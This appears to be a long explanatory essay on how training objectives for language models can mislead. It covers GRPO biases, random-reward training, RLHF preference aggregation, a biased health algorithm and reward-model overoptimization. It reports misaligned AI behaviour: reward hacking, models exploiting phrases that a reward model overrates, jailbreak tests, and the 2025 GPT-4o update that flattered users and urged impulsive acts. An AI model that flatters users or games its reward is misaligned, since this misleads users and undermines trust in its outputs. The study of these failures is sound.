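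They also tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero. It wrote phrases such as "Wait, I'm overthinking" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero used such phrases more often, but its answers were not necessarily more accurate when it did.

*RL in Name Only* (2025) found the same length bias in a separate analysis. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends Dr. GRPO to engineers whose models write longer answers without becoming more accurate.

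The problem predates GRPO. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source programs for PPO, an earlier method whose formula doesn't divide by length, and found that all five did. They suspect that programmers carried the habit over from the first phase of training, where every block of text has the same length and the division is harmless. Anyone who read only the formula would have been wrong about what the programs were maximising. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (Shulgin, 2026) shows that other practical shortcuts have similar effects. For example, training parts of a network separately can lead to a solution that isn't the best one for the whole network.

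Liu and colleagues also call the division by the standard deviation a bias, because it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* argues against the extra weight on easy questions but for even more weight on hard ones. Both papers agree about what the formula does. The division is a bias only if the goal is to maximise the average chance of a correct answer, and developers don't always want that. A company that answers routine homework questions probably does. A mathematician who needs one proof of an unsolved problem, and can check every attempt, would gladly accept more failures on easy questions for a better chance of finding it.

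### Training on random rewards

Surprising evidence about what a reward achieves came from replacing it with a worthless one. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. They kept the training settings the same but changed the rule for scoring answers and, in one version, the selection of questions.

One version of the training rewarded correct answers. Another rewarded the answer that the untrained model gave most often in 64 attempts. A third rewarded any answer that put a box round its final result, whatever the box contained. A fourth used only questions whose most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer. In the last, a coin toss determined whether each answer was rewarded.

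Before training, the model solved 49.4 per cent of MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems. Rewarding correct answers added 29.1 percentage points, and rewarding the most common answer added 27.1. Rewarding wrong answers added 24.1, rewarding answers at random added 21.4, and rewarding any answer placed in a box added 13.8.

The coin toss shows that most of the gain on this benchmark could occur without any information about which answers were correct. A developer who saw only the first result could easily have concluded that the model improved because training rewarded correct mathematics.

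Llama and OLMo models generally improved little or got worse under the same random and incorrect rewards. Even for the Qwen model, correct rewards were clearly better than the others on AIME 2025, a competition whose problems were written after the model's training data ended. The other rewards changed its score there by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

### Where the gains came from

Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65 per cent of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for the rest. After training on random rewards, as many as 95.6 per cent of its answers contained code.

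They then produced part of the gain without training. When they made each answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", the model's score rose from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent. The same opening lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent. Most of the other models outside the Qwen2.5-Math family also did worse, but the small Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had never written code before, rose from 3 to 13 per cent.

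This doesn't explain how random rewards could favour code. GRPO subtracts the average score, so random rewards push each kind of answer up as often as down. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a rule that limits how far a single round of updates can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20 per cent in either direction, a token with a probability of 0.05 can rise only to 0.06 before the limit applies. A token with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit, though the limit still restricts how far it can fall. Random rewards can therefore reinforce what a model already does often, which for this model included writing code.

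When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off, the steady improvement disappeared, although performance in individual runs still rose or fell by chance. In June 2025 they left the exact mechanism for future work. In their February 2026 revision, they present clipping as the explanation and warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect real improvements in capability.

Other researchers suspect that the model had seen the benchmark before. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this work, reports a test in which researchers gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.60 per cent of the problems, while Llama3.1-8B did so for 3.80 per cent. On a new benchmark that the models could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

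Memorisation alone doesn't explain why the model had to be trained before it used what it remembered. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) raises this question and investigates whether training on worthless rewards switches the model from reasoning to recall. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's developers had acknowledged a possible overlap between the model's training data and the benchmark. It also argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are.

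According to *Checking the Checkers*, a third group thinks that the effect of clipping is too small and that the model's initial capability is what matters. This group also found gains from random rewards outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports related evidence from an OLMo model trained on strings of random tokens instead of questions, with its answers rewarded at random. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The paper suggests that the instruction can prompt useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforce. It reports the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

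*Checking the Checkers* considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models. Both explanations could also be true, since a model could remember some answers and write code more often.

### A low starting point

Some of the reported gain may come from underestimating how well the model performed before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu question several reported gains, including those in *Spurious Rewards*, because the scores before training were too low. They argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat showing the same model a few worked examples.

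Liu and colleagues had found that untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 50.6 per cent of MATH-500 when each question was put in Qwen's standard template, and 69.0 per cent when it was given the question alone. Deleting the template therefore achieved nearly as much as 300 steps of training with random rewards, which had brought the model to 70.8 per cent, though the two groups' test conditions may have differed slightly. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same team as *Spurious Rewards*, similarly reports that adding a piece of irrelevant text to the prompt raised the score by 19.4 points.

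These comparisons make the correct rewards' contribution look much smaller. Training on them raised the model's score by 29.1 points over the original baseline, to 78.5 per cent. But that is only 7.7 points above training on random rewards, and 9.5 above the untrained model without the template. The correct rewards still seem to have helped, especially as they also did best on the newer problems. A developer who credits them with all 29.1 points, though, will expect too much from the same reward on a Llama model or on unpublished problems.

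### Correct answers and correct reasoning

A reward that depends only on whether the answer is correct doesn't directly reward correct reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that it does so indirectly. They assume that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does, and prove that GRPO then makes sound reasoning more common when its groups of sampled answers are large.

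Suppose half of a model's attempts use sound reasoning and reach the right answer 90 per cent of the time, while the other half use unsound reasoning and reach it 30 per cent of the time. The average score is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Sound attempts then get an average weight of +0.61 and unsound ones −0.61, although the scoring program checks only the final answers.

The conclusion depends on the assumption. If the model has memorised many answers, recall might be right 95 per cent of the time and careful reasoning only 75 per cent. With equal numbers of each, recall gets an average weight of +0.28 and reasoning gets −0.28, so the same procedure teaches the model to reason less. A developer can't tell from the theorem whether the assumption holds for her model, and the score rises either way.

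The theorem is part of a dispute about whether this training teaches models anything new. Some researchers found that, given enough attempts at each question, an untrained model solves at least as many as a trained one. For example, an untrained model with a 5 per cent chance of solving any question on each attempt scores 5 per cent with one attempt and over 99 per cent with 100. A trained model that always solves half the questions and never solves the rest scores 50 per cent either way. On this view, training makes the model more reliable on some questions it could already solve, and may make it unable to solve others.

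Wen and colleagues reply that an untrained model often reaches the right answer through bad reasoning, so many of the successes it achieves only after many attempts shouldn't count. They had another language model judge the reasoning in each solution, and counted a solution only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. By this measure, a trained model with 32 billion parameters did better than its untrained version for every number of attempts up to 1,024. The judging model could also make mistakes, although Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand.

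Their experiment is better evidence about reasoning than a higher benchmark score would have been, because the reward never used the judge's verdicts. A benchmark score shows how well the combination of model, data, prompt, code and reward works on similar questions. That is often enough for a developer to decide whether to use the model for such questions. She can also find out what the reward contributed without knowing why anyone should maximise an arcsine. To do so, she can repeat the training with a random reward and on a second family of models, and test both families on problems written after their training data ended.

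## Whether objectives built from human preferences can be checked

A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, and Foucault could test two accounts of refraction by comparing the speed of light in air and water. It is less clear how to check an objective that stands for what people want. If a reward model scores one reply to a grieving user higher than another, no instrument can show which reply was better. A developer can easily test whether the scores predict people's choices, but scores that pass this test can still be a very poor guide to what people need, because people may not choose what they need.

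### The standard preference objective

Developers call training with a reward model reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes it as the foundational technique of current alignment work, in use at all the leading laboratories. The formula that links the reward model's scores to people's choices comes from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. If two answers *a* and *b* have scores *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*), the probability that a person prefers *a* is

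exp(*r*(*a*)) / (exp(*r*(*a*)) + exp(*r*(*b*))),

where exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*. Only the gap between the scores matters.

After fitting the reward model, the developer trains the language model to maximise

average reward − *τ* × KL,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The number *τ* sets the price of moving. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the exact solution, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(*r*/*τ*). Suppose the starting model gives one answer 99 per cent of the time and another 1 per cent, and the rare answer scores one point higher. If *τ* is 1, the rare answer's share rises to 2.7 per cent. If *τ* is 0.1, it rises to 99.6 per cent.

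The penalty keeps the model's answers close to the kinds that people compared, where the scores are most trustworthy. But engineers choose *τ* without input from the raters.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) shows how to skip the separate reward model. The exact solution links every set of answer probabilities to an implied reward, so engineers can fit the language model directly to the comparisons. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) argues that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only under a usually unstated assumption. Both methods rely on Bradley and Terry's formula.

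### What the formula assumes about people

The formula assumes that every answer has one true reward, which people perceive with random error. It therefore treats two raters who disagree like two astronomers who measure different positions for the same star. That may be reasonable when the raters are judging whether a summary leaves out an important fact, but when they are judging a joke about religion, their disagreement may be real variation, and treating it as error repeats Quetelet's mistake about the recruits.

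Some of the assumptions are easy to test. If 73 per cent of people prefer A to B and 73 per cent prefer B to C, the formula scores A one point above B and B one point above C, so A is two points above C. It then predicts that 88 per cent will prefer A to C, which a developer can check by counting how many people do.

The assumption that errors are random is much harder to test. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that people's mistakes are often systematic, as when the wording of a choice changes what they pick. They also cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that even a preference for simple explanations can't rule out the absurd theory that people consistently act against their own preferences. More comparisons of the same kind therefore can't show whether an odd choice was a mistake or an unusual taste unless they are combined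 with other knowledge about people.

### Pooling opinions as an election

Developers almost always combine comparisons from many people. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, asked what the fitted scores mean when those people want different things. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as the rater's identity.

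If raters compare all pairs of answers equally often, the scores fitted to their choices rank answers by how often each one wins. This is the Borda count, a long-studied voting rule. The rankings match because, at the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it also has more actual wins.

Suppose 60 per cent of people rank three answers A, B, C, and 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. The table gives the share of people who prefer the answer in each row to the one in each column.

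| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.4 |

B has the highest total, although 60 per cent of people prefer A to B. If we set C's score at 0, the best fit gives A about 1.24 and B about 1.55. The reward model therefore predicts that 58 per cent of people prefer B to A, when only 40 per cent do. If the three answers start out equally likely and *τ* is 0.1, the trained model produces B about 95 per cent of the time.

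Without C, A beats B by 0.6 to 0.4, and the trained model gives A about 98 per cent of the time. Including C changes the result, even though nobody ranks it first. Both groups rank C directly below B, as they might rank a slightly worse draft of the same reply, so anyone who adds weak variants of B to the comparisons helps B win.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses the same pattern of votes, with five people choosing colours, and calls the result counterintuitive, but it is not necessarily bad. Suppose the majority values A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, while the minority values B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0. The average value is 0.94 for B and 0.60 for A, so B is the better choice. If the majority instead values B at 0.1, and the minority values C at 0.9 and A at 0.8, the averages become 0.46 for B and 0.92 for A, so A is the better choice. People who always pick the answer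 they value more would make the same choices in both cases.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average values from such comparisons, however many it has. They also found that the fitted scores do give the right order when people's valuations vary independently and in the same way for every answer. Ordinary differences in taste might come close to meeting this condition, but differences over a topic that matters enormously to a few people do not.

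Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises American school students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. If the information is worth 20 points to each of the 20 per cent who need it and minus 1 point to each of the others, including it gains 3.2 points per student on average. But answers that include it lose four comparisons out of five, so training removes it. They add that giving more weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

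Raters can also gain by lying. In the example with three answers, people in the majority can falsely claim to prefer C to B. If more than a third of them do so, B's total falls below 1.2 and A wins.

### Detecting a disagreement

Hidden context can come from the instructions given to raters as well as from the raters themselves. In a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, raters had instructions to choose the more helpful answer in some comparisons and the more harmless one in others. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving harmful help. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer above a safe one 52.4 per cent of the time, compared with 3.7 per cent for the one trained on harmlessness and 25.1 per cent for the combined one. But the harmlessness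 model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, agreeing with the raters 49.5 per cent of the time.

They then trained models that predict a range of scores for each answer rather than a single score. In one version, differences between answers accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77 per cent on the harmlessness data, but 53 per cent on the combined data. This drop revealed the conflict even though the model had no information about the two sets of instructions. In another version, judging each answer by the bottom of its range instead of its average reduced the preference for harmful answers from 32.1 to 13.4 per cent and left accuracy on helpfulness at 66.2 per cent.

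A developer can therefore detect a disagreement that a single score doesn't show, but the method doesn't determine which side she should favour. Judging by the bottom of the range is cautious and makes sense for jailbreaks, but it might also suppress a useful answer that a few raters disliked.

### Conditions that a fair rule should meet

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, can be used to examine an objective without knowing the right answer. Theorists state conditions, called axioms, that any reasonable voting rule should meet, and work out which rules meet them. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, applied two of these axioms to reward models. Pareto optimality requires the reward model to score one answer above another if everyone prefers it. Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward model to produce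 the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, if one exists.

The example with A, B and C breaks the second axiom because the majority ranking is A, B, C but the reward model's is B, A, C.

When scores can take any value, the fitted scores always satisfy the first axiom, which requires them to respect unanimous preferences. But a real reward model has to score answers that weren't in its training data, so it computes scores from an answer's features. Ge and colleagues studied the simplest kind, which takes a weighted sum of the features, as the last layer of a reward model typically does. They proved that fitting such a model with log loss, or any of a wide range of similar losses, can break both axioms.

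A fitted model can go against a unanimous preference. Suppose everyone wants accurate answers but cares more about tone, and 60 per cent like formal answers while 40 per cent dislike them. In one comparison, the first answer is three points more formal than the second and equally accurate. In another, it is one point more formal and one point less accurate. Both times, 60 per cent choose the more formal answer. The formula can match this only if that answer scores 0.41 higher, so each point of formality must add 0.135 to the score and each point of accuracy must subtract 0.27. The fitted model therefore gives a higher score to the less accurate of two otherwise identical answers, although every rater would prefer the more accurate one.

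Asking people to compare answers that differ only in accuracy would expose this particular mistake. But Ge and colleagues' proof also covers cases in which raters compare every pair equally often. They designed another rule that meets both axioms. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes a practical algorithm that, on artificial and real data, breaks the axioms less often than the usual fit, but it leaves open how to run the algorithm efficiently with many answers. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) describes work that changes the weights in the Bradley–Terry loss so that near-copies of an answer, such as C in the example, no longer distort the result.

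The two axioms don't deserve equal weight. An objective that ignores a unanimous preference is hard to defend, but the majority axiom would require the college chatbot to leave out the Pell Grant. That axiom may also seldom apply, because majority preferences can form a cycle. If equal numbers of people rank three answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A, so no ranking agrees with every majority. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that, for general preferences, such a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of raters grows.

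The same paper also reports a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF satisfies majority consistency if only one person labels each pair. That is some reassurance about the fitting procedure, but one person's label can differ from what most people would have chosen, and the procedure can't correct for opinions that nobody collected.

### How far average welfare can fall short

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines how much worse off users could be because developers see only users' comparisons. It measures this by distortion, the highest average value any permitted model could give users divided by the average value the trained model gives them. A distortion of 2 means the average value users get is half what it could have been.

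In this setup, each person gives every answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers by the Bradley–Terry formula, using her values multiplied by a number β. If β is 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3 per cent of the time. If her values differ by only 0.1, she picks the answer she values more 62 per cent of the time.

Gölz and colleagues showed that no method can guarantee a distortion below about β/2 if each person makes only one comparison. Suppose about 20 per cent of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while the rest value the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. The special answer wins half of its comparisons with every other answer, because the minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one cancel out. Comparisons between the other answers are also even. The special answer has an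 average value of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others, but even infinitely many votes would not reveal which answer it is.

When β is 5, the exact limit is 2.53, so a method can guarantee users only about 39 per cent of the best possible average. Gölz and colleagues prove that the worst case for RLHF without the penalty for moving is above 2.53 but no higher than about 6.4. They reach the limit exactly with Nash learning, an alternative that doesn't score answers. It searches for a mixture of answers that would win at least half its comparisons against any other permitted mixture. It would always give A in the example with A, B and C, and would give each answer a third of the time in the three-way cycle.

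When the model can move only a limited distance from the starting model, RLHF's worst case grows exponentially with β. In the example that proves this, raters mostly compare each of two answers with a third that the starting model almost never gives. The two answers' scores then depend on how they do against the third, and the one that does slightly better may be far worse for users on average. The model can't move far enough to give the third answer, so it learns to give the worse of the other two. This example requires the compared answers to be very different from the ones the starting model usually gives. Gölz and colleagues don't know how bad the worst case is when the two sets of answers are similar.

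These are worst cases and don't show how much welfare is lost with existing chatbots. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, lists a reply whose title calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner". Other theorists have continued the work, for instance in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026), which studies the same kind of loss for a range of voting rules.

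A group can also do badly when the average is high. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines whether the best guarantee can hold for many overlapping groups at once. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) puts several aims into one mathematical framework, including maximising average welfare, limiting harm, and giving nobody a reason to lie. One rule that meets the last aim picks a person at random and follows her ranking, so it would give A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent. The mathematics shows what each aim would require of a model but gives no reason to prefer one aim to another.

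### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't be aiming at preferences, an objection that better voting rules don't answer. They say people form preferences from their values and reasons, often while making a choice. Preferences also change, and people who have few options may learn to want little. An assistant that satisfies someone's current preferences could keep her in that position, or change what she wants so that she is easier to satisfy.

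Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that developers misdescribe what raters do. A rater who picks the more helpful of two answers is usually judging how well each meets a standard of helpfulness, not reporting what she wants for herself. Her choice is then evidence about the standard, and a majority can be wrong about it. For example, an antisemitic trope is still harmful if most raters don't recognise it. The researchers suggest that the people most affected by a harm might be better judges of it, partly because they often know more about its effects.

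What preference data can show also depends on the question people were asked. If most users said they would enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, that would be good evidence that they would enjoy it, but poor evidence that the chatbot should do it, because nobody had asked the writers.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a reward model's single score can work for a narrow task, such as planning a trip, where people are willing to trade time against comfort. For a general assistant, they want standards that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated. This is close to Gabriel's demand for principles that people with different beliefs could accept. Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, accept a single score only if the aims are measurable, comparable, stable and legitimate to trade against each other. For example, an answer that gains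 10 points for helpfulness and loses 5 for revealing a stranger's medical history has a positive total, even though the stranger never agreed to the trade.

This proposal makes some checks easier. An assistant that flatters its user may satisfy her preferences, but it breaks a rule against telling users falsehoods, and a fact-checker can show that without asking whether she was pleased. Other standards, such as respecting a user's autonomy, are so vague that developers would have to ask people to judge particular answers, which brings back the problem of combining their judgements. Negotiation doesn't solve that problem, because someone has to decide who takes part and what happens when the participants can't agree.

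### Who judges the results

A developer could defend RLHF as a tool without claiming that its reward measures human values. People should then judge it by the assistants it produces, she could say, as Heaviside judged his operators by the currents they predicted. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that preference learning has had some success. The defence is fair but incomplete, because Heaviside could compare his answers with a measured current, whereas the developer has to say who judges the assistant and by what standard.

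If the people judging a model are the raters who supplied its training data, or people like them, their approval mainly shows that the training worked. It can't reveal what they all overlook. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the related point that a model trained on the pooled choices of contractors who don't represent the public follows a particular way of combining those choices, not society's preferences.

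Public leaderboards use a wider group of judges. On Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two unnamed models, and the site ranks models by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to the results. Gölz and colleagues point out that the ranking has the same weakness as RLHF run without the penalty. The top model could be much less useful on average than one below it, and the ranking can depend on which models the site pairs most often. A high rank is new evidence because it comes from new people and questions, but it is not an independent check on whether pooled comparisons are a good measure of usefulness.

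Users also judge an answer before they know its consequences. A user may rate an assistant highly for confidently recommending a visa, then rate it very low on learning at the border that the visa was wrong. Rewarding immediate approval can also encourage flattery, as OpenAI found with ChatGPT in 2025. *RLHS* (2025) proposes collecting feedback after the evaluator has seen an answer's consequences, and reports that models trained this way served users' underlying interests better. It uses an AI model to simulate the consequences because waiting for real ones would take too long. The feedback is then only as good as the simulation, which a developer would still need to check by following some real users.

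### A health algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, shows what a more independent check can reveal. American health systems use commercial algorithms to select patients with complex needs for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, tools of this kind assess about 200 million people a year. The algorithm examined in the study predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and its users took a high predicted cost as a sign of great need.

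Obermeyer and colleagues had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3 per cent, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th percentile. The researchers compared the scores with diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, 26.3 per cent more than the 3.8 for White patients with the same score.

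*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that the algorithm predicted costs, as its designers had asked, and did so equally well for Black and White patients. But hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, because Black patients had less access to care. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58 per cent more chronic illnesses (1.90 compared with 1.20) but cost only 12 per cent more ($8,442 compared with $7,540). They made fewer outpatient visits and more emergency visits. Testing the cost predictions on many more patients would not have exposed the problem, because the predictions were accurate.

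Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They also retrained the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost, which HealthExec reports reduced the bias by 84 per cent. The team then worked with the developer, and Obermeyer told Scientific American that he hoped manufacturers would do basic audits before their products reached patients.

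Illness counts are also a proxy. They give mild arthritis the same weight as kidney failure, and they don't show who would benefit most from a nurse's help. The health systems assumed that the sickest patients would. But Black patients also had higher average blood pressure and blood sugar, which don't depend on how anyone counts illnesses. When several measures not used in training agree, the case against the original target is strong even if none of them is perfect.

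Chatbot developers could look for similar measures. A tutoring company can give its pupils an exam written by someone else, and a medical service can follow up its patients. There may be no comparable measure for a eulogy or a political argument, in which case the developer should claim only that people liked the result. Even with a good measure, developers need to be able to compare groups of users, since the hospital's problem didn't show up in its overall cost predictions. A developer who pooled the raters' choices without recording anything about who made them can't find out whose preferences the reward model gets wrong.

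## What happens when an objective is pursued harder

Training changes a language model until its answers score well. Afterwards, the model may give answers unlike any people examined when they checked whether the score was reliable. By contrast, patients didn't change their illnesses to get higher scores from the hospital's algorithm, and light takes the same path into water whatever principle a physicist uses to predict it.

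Suppose a reward model scores 999 in 1,000 answers correctly, giving them between 0 and 5 points. The remaining answer is worthless but scores 10 because it contains a phrase that the reward model overrates. A developer who checks 100 answers at random has a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. She then has the language model write multiple answers to each request and sends the user the one with the highest score. With 10 answers per request, the user gets a worthless one 1 per cent of the time. With 1,000 answers this happens 63 per cent of the time, and with 5,000 it rises to 99 per cent.

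The developer checked the reward model on a fair sample of ordinary answers, and the reward model has not changed since. Her check became a poor guide because choosing answers by score favours those that the reward model overrates. Training a model on the score is like rebuilding Hausman's used car after the test drive.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart stated a version of what is now called Goodhart's law in 1975, when writing about British monetary policy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traces the law's modern form to Keith Hoskin in 1996 and words it as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is too strong as a general rule, because a pupil who studies harder for a better mark usually learns more as well.

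In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant described four ways a measure can fail when people aim at it. The mildest, regressional Goodhart, comes from random error. Suppose an answer's score is its quality plus a random error, and both follow normal curves with the same spread. An answer that scores 2 points above average is typically only 1 point better in quality, because choosing high-scoring answers also favours those whose errors raised their scores. The developer gets a smaller improvement than the scores indicate, but higher-scoring answers are still better on average.

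In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds for ordinary answers doesn't hold for unusual ones. For example, longer answers may be better up to a page and worse after that. In causal Goodhart, the score rewards something that accompanies quality without producing it. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. In adversarial Goodhart, the model itself manipulates the score.

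### An experiment with a known right answer

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to measure how the quality of a model's answers changes as the model is pushed towards a higher reward. Asking people to judge the answers at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against a smaller model while recording the gold score. Felsenstein had tested parsimony in a similar way.

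One method of optimisation was best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. The more answers there are to choose from, the further the chosen ones move from what the language model usually writes. Gao and colleagues measured this distance by *d*, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. For best-of-*n* sampling, the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. They found that the gold score closely followed the curve

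*R* = *d*(α − β*d*),

where α and β depend on the small reward model, and the starting model's average score is zero. The table shows the curve for α = 1 and β = 0.1.

| Distance *d* | Answers to choose from | True quality *R* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 147 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 200 billion | 2.5 |
| 10 | about 7 × 10⁴³ | 0 |

Quality peaks at *d* = 5 and falls back to its starting value at *d* = 10. The last two rows only illustrate the formula, because nobody could sample as many answers as they require. With a worse reward model, the peak comes much sooner. If β is 0.3, quality peaks at *d* = 1.67, which takes only about 43 answers.

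Gao and colleagues chose the formula after looking at results for up to 1,000 answers, then used it to predict results for up to 60,000, which corresponds to a distance of about 3.2. The prediction was accurate, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to results they had already seen.

Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with the slightly different curve *d*(α − β log *d*). It moved the model much further for the same improvement, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to the safe distance for another. Larger reward models withstood optimisation better, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The penalty for moving away from the starting model, which developers commonly use to prevent over-optimisation, didn't improve quality at any given distance. It had the same effect as stopping early,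 though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Random error alone can't explain why quality fell, because under the simple assumptions above quality would keep rising with the score. Gao and colleagues mainly blame extremal failure, in which training produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. They didn't expect to see adversarial failure because their models weren't capable enough. They advised caution in applying their curves to models that are capable enough.

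A developer who trains on real preferences has no gold model to measure quality against. She sees her reward model's score, and in these experiments the reward model's score kept rising while quality fell. The experiments also leave out the possibility that people choose answers that are bad for them.

### What later research confirmed and revised

The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao's reinforcement-learning curve also fits results from methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, with GPT-4's judgments used as a proxy for true quality. A quadratic in *d* fitted about as well, so the exact shape of the curve remains uncertain. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

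Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much further a developer can safely optimise if she collects more comparisons. They assumed that the quality of possible answers is normally distributed, and proved two limits on the improvement. The first is about 1.4 times *d*, in standard deviations of quality, which agrees with the early, rising part of Gao's curve. The second grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only about 40 per cent.

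Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the square root of the logarithm accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak quality, while a straight line accounted for 57.1 per cent. The plain logarithm did almost as well, at 99.0 per cent, so the results support the claim that gains slow down much more strongly than they support this particular formula. They used no human preferences and did not train a language model against the scores, leaving both for future work.

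They advise letting the permitted divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data justifies a divergence only about 2.3 units larger. Collecting new comparisons of the model's latest answers may help more, because the reward model then learns to judge the kind of answer training now produces. Gao and colleagues calculated that this should raise final quality, based on assumptions they hadn't tested.

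Developers probably can't expect to find a proxy that never misleads, however hard they optimise it. Aouad and colleagues cite a proof by Joar Skalse and others that, apart from trivial cases, such a proxy would have to rank all possible models in the same order as the true reward. A developer who could guarantee the same ranking would have little need for a proxy.

### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

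On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more flattering. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

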